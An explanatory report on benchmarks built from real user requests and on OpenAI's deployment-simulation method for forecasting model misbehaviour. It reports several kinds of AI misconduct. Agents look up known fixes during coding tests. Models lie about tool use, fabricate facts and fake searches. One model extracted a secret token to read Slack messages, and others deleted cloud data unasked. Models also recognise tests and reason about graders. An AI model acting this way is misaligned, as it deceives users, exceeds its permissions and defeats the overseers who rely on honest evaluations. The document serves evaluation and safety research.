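Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that DRACO is static. They say the pipeline can be automated to produce new tasks, with people doing the final checks, but that the rubrics still depend heavily on experts. First drafts of rubrics for another 100 tasks would take 75 to 100 hours of expert time, before any reviews or revisions. That seems manageable for Perplexity, yet in September 2026 Anthropic was still testing new models on a set of 100 tasks with the same substitute judge. Perplexity could also write rubrics for some of the requests it didn't use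 and keep those tasks private. If new models did much better on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, and older models didn't, contamination would be the likely reason.

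## CursorBench and RealClawBench: tasks from coding sessions

A coding request often doesn't make sense by itself, whereas a research request like DRACO's usually does. One task in CursorBench, a private benchmark from the coding company Cursor, consists of only an error report and the word "fix". In another, the developer blames the wrong part of the program. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of the engineer who maintains the benchmark.

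To attempt such a task, a model needs the project's files as they were when the developer typed the request. It also needs tools to search the files, edit them and run commands. A program called a harness provides these tools and carries out the model's commands. The benchmark's makers need a way to check the changed files, because the model may report a repair it never made.

In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader misses if it sees only the agent's final answer. They had a language model grade 281 tasks and compared its verdicts with people's. The model agreed with people on 31.7% of tasks when it saw the request, the grading criteria and the final answer, and on 81.5% when it could also see evidence of what the agent had done.

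### CursorBench and its engineers' requests

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on other companies' models or Cursor's own. According to Anthropic, Cursor built CursorBench after noticing that scores on public benchmarks no longer matched developers' reactions to new models.

CursorBench draws its tasks from Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. If a developer asks the agent to repair a file uploader and then commits the resulting code to the project's history, Cursor Blame links that code to the request. This gives the benchmark a real request and a solution that the developer was willing to keep. CursorBench leaves the requests short and vague.

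*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) reports that Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, said the requests and code changes in the tasks came from Cursor's engineers. Cursor's own description, "real Cursor sessions", could be read to mean that customers wrote them. The requests are still real user queries, since the engineers needed the work done. But people who build an AI coding tool probably phrase their requests differently from a bank's programmers, and they work on different code.

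An AI agent grades the results. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* lists correctness, code quality, efficiency and behaviour among the things Cursor assesses. This grader can accept a good solution that differs from the engineer's, which matters when the request was only "fix". It can also make mistakes, and outsiders can't measure how often because they have neither the tasks nor the answers.

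Cursor planned to refresh the benchmark every two to three months, and it has roughly kept to this.

| Version | Tasks added |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (March 2026) | Editing, reorganising code and fixing bugs |
| 3.1 | Understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code |
| 3.2 | Following instructions and advanced use of tools |
| 4.0 (September 2026) | Longer tasks, including investigations, working out what the developer wants and keeping to a design |

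These updates make the test broader and harder, but Cursor's list of changes covers only additions and improved grading. If old tasks stay in the test, a new version reduces the share of any leaked tasks but doesn't remove them. New versions also make scores harder to compare. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on version 4.0 and, according to Cursor, 48.6% on version 4.1 at the same reasoning effort.

On version 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5's scores ranged from 43.7% at low effort, at $1.17 per task, to 57.8% at maximum effort, at $13.43. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's review of version 3.1, points out that Cursor hasn't published the number of tasks, which readers would need to work out which differences are meaningful. With 200 tasks, for example, a score of 56% would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and most neighbouring models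 on the leaderboard would be indistinguishable.

### How Cursor's code got into Grok 4.5

Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. It left the model's CursorBench score out of the launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Cursor explained in a footnote that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark. Cursor removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to CursorBench.

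Training on the code can help a model even if it has never seen any of the test's requests. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example repaired the uploader in May. The test gives a model the code from just before the repair. A snapshot from June would contain the repair, so a model trained on it would have seen the answer. A snapshot from April wouldn't, but it would still teach the model where things are in the codebase and how Cursor's engineers write code. Cursor hasn't said whether the snapshot contained solutions to any of the tasks.

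Django's public code leaked the answers to SWE-bench in the same way, but Cursor's code was never public. Keeping it off the web protected it from other companies' crawlers, but not from a training project that Cursor took part in. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including existing software and developers' interactions with agents. The original session behind a CursorBench task is one of those interactions. Cursor has reported only the leak of its codebase, but a company in this position has to exclude the sessions, the code and any copies of either from the training data.

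Doing this reliably is difficult because the people who assemble training data need to know which material the test uses, while the people who maintain the test have good reason to tell as few colleagues as possible. One solution is to exclude whole repositories (a project's code and its history) rather than individual tasks, so the training team never has to see the test.

Removing the data also helps only if the new model inherits nothing from the contaminated one. If a developer continues training from Grok 4.5, the new model may keep what Grok 4.5 learned from the data.

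Other developers may also have received parts of the test, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending that developer the request and every file the agent opens. The engineer's original session may already have sent much of the same material to the company whose model the engineer was using.

Cursor's neutrality was already doubtful when it sold its own models, although Anthropic's profile calls it an "unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model. SpaceX now controls both Cursor and Grok, according to IDC (2026), a market research firm. The scores don't suggest blatant favouritism. On version 4.0, Grok 4.7's best result ranked 20th of the 81 listed, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked 73rd. Cursor also deserves credit for disclosing the leak, which outsiders could not easily have found.

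### RealClawBench: rebuilding the workspace

RealClawBench also uses employees' sessions, but its makers released the finished tasks. The sessions come from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with a user's files and tools. Lv and colleagues describe them as ordinary use by real users of a deployed system, and add in their ethics statement that all the users worked for the organisation that ran this installation of OpenClaw.

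The researchers started with 110,170 sessions.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| After removing automatic messages | 40,713 |
| Clear requests without secrets or repeats | 6,995 |
| Requests whose result a program could check | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
| Tasks that passed manual review | 281 |

About one session in 390 became a task. The researchers built tasks from only a sample, so the other sessions weren't necessarily unusable.

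For each task, they rebuilt the user's workspace from the files, commands and other traces in the session. If a task depended on a private service, they replaced the service with a stand-in or dropped the task. They rewrote the request so it made sense without the earlier conversation, and wrote a program to check the result. People reviewed every task for private information.

In one task, the agent has to fix a security flaw in a login script. The script puts an outside service's error message into its own error report, and that message could contain a user's access token. The project already has a function for removing such secrets, so the agent only has to use it. A program then checks several things, including whether the unsafe code is gone, whether the script still raises an error and whether the agent has printed a required confirmation.

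Only 18 of 44 attempts passed. Some agents deserved to fail because they deleted important functions while making the repair. Others fixed the leak but didn't print the confirmation. Those failures are evidence of how well the agents follow instructions, but a developer who wanted the leak fixed might have been satisfied.

Rewriting also makes the requests more explicit. A task about an educational animation specifies the output file, seven named scenes and the exact picture size, far more detail than a request like "fix" gives. Lv and colleagues count such features as signs of realism and report that 91.8% of their tasks state an explicit constraint. But they counted them in the rewritten requests, so it isn't clear how much of this detail came from the users. They have better evidence that the tasks preserve the mix of work in the original sessions. For example, the proportions of task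 types changed little between the 76,155 sessions and the final 281 tasks.

Fourteen models each ran the benchmark three times. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 65.8%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 65.0%, and GPT-OSS 120B came last with 42.7%. A full run with GPT-5.5 cost about $62, so testing is cheap compared with building the tasks.

The researchers call RealClawBench a live benchmark, and they ran the same process on later sessions to show that it can be updated. They got 34 tasks from 11,638 new sessions with tools. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on these by 9.8 points, or only about three tasks. At this rate, a new set of 281 tasks would require nearly 100,000 sessions, although building tasks from a larger sample would reduce that number.

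Releasing the tasks lets other researchers inspect and rerun them. It also publishes the checking programs, which a developer could use to train a model. The original sessions remain private, but that no longer protects the 281 tasks from being used in training.

### REAP: automatic checks inside Meta

Meta's developers work in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. A benchmark can't simply restore last year's code to recreate a task, because some of the tools needed to run it expire after 30 days and services such as code search cover only recent versions. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the current code and undoes only the change that the developer had asked for. As the rest of the code develops, more of the old changes become impossible to undo cleanly. The benchmark therefore has to keep replacing its tasks, and its protection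 against contamination is partly a by-product of that.

REAP is the process for building the benchmark, which is called Harvest. It keeps the developers' exact words and works as follows:

1. It finds conversations with a single request whose code Meta later adopted.
2. It removes automatic messages, as well as requests that identify the finished code change, because an agent could look that change up.
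3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorts the requests into 17 types and keeps the types that tests can check.
4. The system undoes each code change and finds existing tests that the change might affect.
5. A Claude agent reads these tests and discards those unrelated to the change.
6. The system runs the remaining tests three times without the change, and keeps those that fail on the third run. The first two runs are warm-ups, since early runs often fail for unrelated reasons.

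The researchers got 132 tasks from tens of thousands of code changes, or around 1% at most. They got only 108 when they ran the tests before checking their relevance, partly because a single run can fail when a server is overloaded.

Two of the researchers checked the automatic decisions by hand. The model agreed with their final verdict on 87% of 100 requests and 86% of 50 tests. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers had agreed with each other on 85% of the requests and 70% of the tests. A verdict reached after discussion is easier to match than one person's first opinion, so the two figures for tests aren't directly comparable, although Jha and colleagues present them as the model beating the agreement between people. Still, the results suggest that the automatic checks are good enough for a benchmark that nobody has time to review by hand every few weeks.

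Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a percentage point of it, so the researchers treat the three as tied.

Jha and colleagues describe Meta's code as unseen by models. That is plausible for the models they tested, because they all came from other companies. But Meta also trains models, so if it tested one of its own models with Harvest, it would have to rule out the mistake that affected Grok 4.5.

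### Requests that take more than one message

Harvest includes only conversations with a single request, although developers often add or change requirements as they go. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system that combines all the relevant messages, sometimes from several sessions, into one complete description of the task. In SessionFarmer's benchmarks, 87.6% of tasks depend on something the developer wrote after the first message.

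They found that for tasks that took one session, a description based on the first message alone covered 49% of the requirements, while one based on the whole session covered 78%. For tasks that took several sessions, the figures were 26% and 75%. A benchmark that uses only first messages therefore either leaves out much of what developers want or, like Harvest, has to select the unusual cases where one message was enough.

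The researchers built a public benchmark, CropChat, with 242 tasks made from 5,851 published sessions, and a private one with 56 tasks from a company's internal sessions. The best result on CropChat was 39.3%, by Kimi K3 using the Codex harness. The same model scored 30.9% with the Pi harness, so scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

Language models also wrote CropChat's tests. Such tests can wrongly reject correct solutions because they tend to require the same function names or file locations as the original code. Lu and colleagues had one agent revise the tests after seeing another agent's attempt at the task. They then used GPT-6 Astra to judge which solutions were correct on 30 tasks whose tests had changed. The revision reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct solutions that the tests rejected from 68% to 34%, but it raised the share of incorrect solutions that passed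 from 8% to 24%. A score of 39.3% may therefore reflect the tests as much as the model. Older benchmarks have this problem too. In the same analysis, the official tests for SWE-Bench Pro rejected 32.5% of correct solutions and accepted 40% of incorrect ones.

### SWE-rebench: new public issues

SWE-rebench uses problems that people reported on GitHub, not private sessions. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned as contaminated, also uses GitHub problems, but SWE-rebench's makers keep adding new ones. Each task has a date, so a reader can judge a model only by its results on problems dated after its training cutoff.

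*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to reported problems. It kept the 153,400 changes that were to Python projects, had been accepted by other developers, and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project. A task was kept only if at least one test failed before the repair, every such test passed afterwards, and no other test stopped passing. This produced 21,336 tasks (4.7% of the starting number), far more than any of the private systems did.

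Most of these tasks are meant for training models, and 294 of them formed the first benchmark. By June 2026, the leaderboard's collection had 860 tasks in monthly groups (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*).

There are too many tasks for people to check each one, so the researchers trained a model on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified to label the tasks' quality. The model was right about 79% of the time on whether a problem was clearly described. This is no better than giving every task the most common label, which was correct for 329 of the 413 examples used to check the model (80%). The model was right 67% of the time on whether the tests were sound, compared with 56% for always giving the most common label.

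The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself with the same simple harness and instructions, a useful precaution given how much the harness changed Kimi K3's score. The team's first comparison with SWE-bench Verified suggested that contamination had inflated some models' SWE-bench Verified scores, although differences in scores between the two sets of tasks could also have other causes.

The dates protect against contamination only until the release of newer models, which may have been trained on both the problems and their solutions. The reports are also less like requests to an agent, because people write them for other programmers and usually explain the problem in more detail. A training cutoff also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the solution during the test.

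### Agents that look up the repair

NIST, the US standards agency, calls search-time leakage "solution contamination". In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), Cursor measured how often it happens on coding benchmarks built from public projects.

Jain had an AI agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The agent judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix, without being told whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found it in the project's history, which the test had left in place. Of the successful attempts, 63% relied on retrieval.

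Jain then reran the tests with the project's history hidden and internet access blocked except for downloading software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test that covers more programming languages.

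| Model | Standard conditions | Strict conditions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |

Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about three points under standard conditions but lost by more than four under strict ones. Strict conditions also cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0, removing more than half of the apparent progress.

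A model may retrieve an answer even when it could have solved the task by itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 solved about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix, but its score dropped by only 14 points without internet access. This suggests that it could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. The true share may be higher, because blocking internet access also cuts off documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

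The 87.1% is also suspicious because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Copying or remembering the original fix may help most on tasks that an honest programmer would fail.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Agents searched for answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, and the standard tests used older copies of the projects that still contained the later history, which SWE-bench's makers have since removed. Cursor has an interest in the conclusion, since Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as CursorBench. But the study also reports that Cursor's own product had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

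Private code makes the repair harder to find on the web, but a company's internal tools can also reveal it. Jha and colleagues warn that one tool in Meta's harness might show an agent the change that was undone to create the task, so the agent would only have to reapply it. A private benchmark therefore needs the same checks on what agents can access during the test.

### Secrecy against outside verification

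The benchmarks that are hardest to leak are also the hardest to check.

| Benchmark | Who made the requests | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Cursor's engineers | Scores, costs and general descriptions |
| Harvest | Meta's developers | The method and the instructions for the automatic checks |
| RealClawBench | One organisation's employees | Rewritten tasks, workspaces and checking programs |
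| CropChat | Developers who shared their sessions | Tasks and records of the agents' attempts |
| SWE-rebench | GitHub users | Tasks, tests and original solutions |

OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks, the tests and the solutions. If a similar share of CursorBench's tasks were broken, only Cursor could find out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes CursorBench results, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they don't independently check Cursor's scores.

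A fully published, independent benchmark can still be contaminated, although its independence protects against a company favouring its own products. Digital Applied's May 2026 review contrasts CursorBench with SWE-bench Verified, which it considers trustworthy because no single vendor controls it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had shown that leading models had learned some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions.

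Companies also can't freely publish their tasks, because the tasks contain valuable code. Meta can't release Harvest, and the company behind SessionFarmer's private benchmark won't release that benchmark either. However, Lu and colleagues asked four engineers who had written the original code to review 28 of the private tasks. The engineers accepted the task's boundaries in 94.6% of their 56 reviews, and they accepted the written description in every review that got that far. They know better than any outsider what the work required, but they are employees of the company.

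Under a confidentiality agreement, an outside auditor could check a random sample of tasks and rerun a few models. The auditor could also compare the test with the company's training data, which is the check that would have mattered for Grok 4.5. Cursor could publish details such as the number of tasks, the uncertainty of each score and how often its grader agrees with people, which would require no auditor and reveal none of its code.

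## OpenAI's deployment simulation: replaying real conversations

Cursor and Meta test coding agents on their own developers' requests, while OpenAI can use the public's conversations because it runs ChatGPT. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs what it calls a deployment simulation. It takes conversations that people had with an older model, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts how often its replies break OpenAI's rules or mislead the user.

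The deployment simulation aims to forecast a model's behaviour, not to rank its ability. Conventional safety tests use prompts that researchers wrote or selected because they are likely to cause trouble, so they show whether a model can fail but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI can check a forecast, such as 25 hateful replies per 100,000, against the real rate within weeks of the release.

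### Five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday in Lisbon and then asked what nine nights in a hotel would cost. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI wants to know how it will behave.

1. **Sample.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic. If it picks the hotel question, it keeps the conversation prefix, which ends with that question, and discards GPT-5.2's answer and all later messages.
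2. **Reply.** GPT-5.4 receives the prefix and writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to ChatGPT's.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** A language model grades every reply, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. It might flag a reply that gives "current" hotel prices without having searched for any. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
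5. **Compare.** After the release, the same grader checks real GPT-5.4 conversations.

The study tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies both before and after release, so the fifth step can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all hateful replies both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

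The method also simulates only one reply. In real use, GPT-5.4 would have written the earlier replies too, and the user would have reacted to them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### One forecast and its sampling error

If the grader flags $K$ replies out of $N$, the forecast is

$$\hat r = \frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1} .$$

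The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flags nothing, because the researchers measure errors as ratios. The study used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If the grader flagged 50 of GPT-5.4's replies to them as hateful, the forecast would be 50.5/200,001, or about 25 per 100,000, very close to the study's actual forecast of 25.1 for hate.

For a rare event, the standard error of the count is roughly its square root. For a count of 50, that is about 7, or 3.5 per 100,000, so the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 32 per 100,000. The real rate was 39.0 per 100,000, so sampling error can't explain the whole gap, and something else also made the forecast too low.

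The direction of the forecast was right, though. Hateful replies rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4 in simulation, and from 17.8 to 39.0 in real traffic.

Sampling error is proportionally larger for rarer behaviour. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000, based on only two or three flagged replies. One reply more or fewer would have changed the forecast by more than a third.

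### How the forecasts did

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at its real rates.

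OpenAI's existing method for predicting whether disallowed content will become more or less common uses "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. Deployment simulation also uses real conversations, but OpenAI selects them differently. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the existing method.

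The 13 cases come from three launches, and only four cases concern GPT-5.4, the only launch with blinded forecasts. The challenging prompts missed six cases, three of them on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any of the prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a difference too small to mean much by itself.

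Before a release, a developer also can't know whether the real rate will change enough to meet the 1.5 threshold, and so can't tell whether a forecast belongs to the group with 92% accuracy. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the challenging prompts were right 16 times (59%).

A tougher baseline is to assume that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Deployment simulation was closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

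| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this problem would nearly disappear, but the rate more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

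A few behaviours largely determine the average. The scoring rule penalises a forecast more when it gave the real count a lower probability, which gives common behaviours more weight. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss. The researchers had also mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7 in the registered data, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

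Williams and colleagues report that simulation did better than assuming no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The selection partly explains this result, because assuming no change does worst on the behaviours whose rates changed most.

The correlation of 0.91 between OpenAI's forecasts and the real rates (on a logarithmic scale, over three launches) is weaker evidence than it looks. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible guess will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

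OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so with a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to detect a modest improvement between two models.

The only real test of the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit would have detected it before that model's release, though they ran the audit after the behaviour was known. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new.

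### Errors from the environment and from older prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from ChatGPT or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was collected. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 again after its release, using prefixes from conversations people had with it. The model and the conversations match real use in this second simulation, so any remaining difference comes from the simulated environment. Comparing the two simulations shows the effect of using older prefixes.

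Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real rate is 40 per 100,000. The simulation gives 20 on GPT-5.4's own prefixes and 25 on GPT-5.2's. Then

$$\frac{40}{25} = \frac{40}{20} \times \frac{20}{25}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.6 = 2 \times 0.8 .$$

The environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it by a quarter, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6. The two errors partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

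The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. The result is encouraging for the method because OpenAI has more control over its own software than over what people will ask next month.

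The effect of older prefixes could still grow. The latest GPT-5.2 conversations in the sample were from 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the first from GPT-5.4. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's release than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. Even those would be a poor guide to how a new model would behave if it could do something its predecessor couldn't, because people would start making requests that aren't in the old data.

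### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems because it might delete data or leak secrets, the kind of harm the simulation is meant to forecast. OpenAI also can't restore every outside system to its earlier state. Meta faced a similar problem with Harvest.

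Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could draw on four things:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any failure
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands
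- a database of past commands and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services.

OpenAI measured realism by giving GPT-5.4 the real and simulated continuations of each session and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

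That near-perfect result came after eight rounds of adjusting the instructions for both the simulator and the judge. Later figures are lower. The simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model also acting as the judge, according to its system card (a safety report OpenAI publishes with a release). It won 42.6% of the time for the next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a different approach to the task.

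The simulator still seems realistic enough to predict changes in behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted more cases of serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, down from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are small, but the difference is too large to be sampling error. In one of Astra's flagged attempts, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

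### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is a particular concern for safety tests, since a model might behave well only because it expects someone to check. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test.
- A monitor looked in the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment.
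- Another monitor looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
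| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| MonorepoBench (private) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. Most of its false alarms in real traffic involved schoolwork or people testing the model's abilities, as Arena's visitors do with the strawberry question.

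The last two rows show why evaluation awareness is a separate problem from contamination. OpenAI keeps MonorepoBench and OpenAI-Proof QA private, so a model is unlikely to have learned their answers, yet the classifier labelled nearly all of their tasks as tests. A model can therefore recognise a test it has never seen, and a real conversation it trained on may not look like a test at all. Contamination mainly makes a model look more able than it is, while evaluation awareness can change how it behaves.

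Real queries help with contamination only if they are new to the model. They also help with evaluation awareness because they look like ordinary use, and their age matters less for that. The system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests treating tests that provoke metagaming much like contaminated ones. That makes sense when interpreting scores, because in both cases good results may not carry over to real use. However, replacing the questions with new ones of the same kind would fix only contamination.

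The close match between real and simulated traffic has some limits as evidence. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations with GPT-5.2, so the test doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies. The classifier also had to tell tests from real use, which is easier to get "wrong" than telling a simulated conversation from its original. The simulated rates are slightly lower than the real ones, which is odd if simulation adds clues. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, and simulations without simulated tools have fewer of them.

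Newer models may be more likely to recognise a simulation. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed any awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The awareness expressed in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better behaviour, though unexpressed awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

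OpenAI considers the 42.6% win rate a better guide to evaluation awareness than the 9.6% figure, because the original sessions came from a mixture of models. But the win rate measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol can pick out the simulation when it sees both versions, not what Astra noticed while working on the task.

### WildChat as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat, the public log that Ai2 collected in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested whether it could replace private data. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with each model's real rates on ChatGPT.

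Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. But WildChat was much less useful for comparing models. In 63.9% of cases, its forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, while random guessing would get 50%.

Companies also rarely show outsiders a model's full reasoning, which a grader may need to tell whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. In their companion post, Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with two more models, GPT-5 and o3, and got larger errors. The table gives the average errors for misaligned behaviour, excluding disallowed content.

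| | Paper (three models) | Companion post (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Grader doesn't see it | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

On average, losing access to the reasoning therefore matters less than one might expect, but it matters more for some behaviours. In the companion post, for example, the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat's main weakness is how little tool use it contains. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. That figure can't be on the same scale as the averages in the table. An error can't be smaller than 1, and these six are most of the misaligned behaviours in the post, so the average would have to be far above 3.6. They call the 37-fold figure "raw", so it may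 leave out the added half that keeps ratios from becoming huge when a count is near zero. WildChat is clearly a worse guide to agents' behaviour, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

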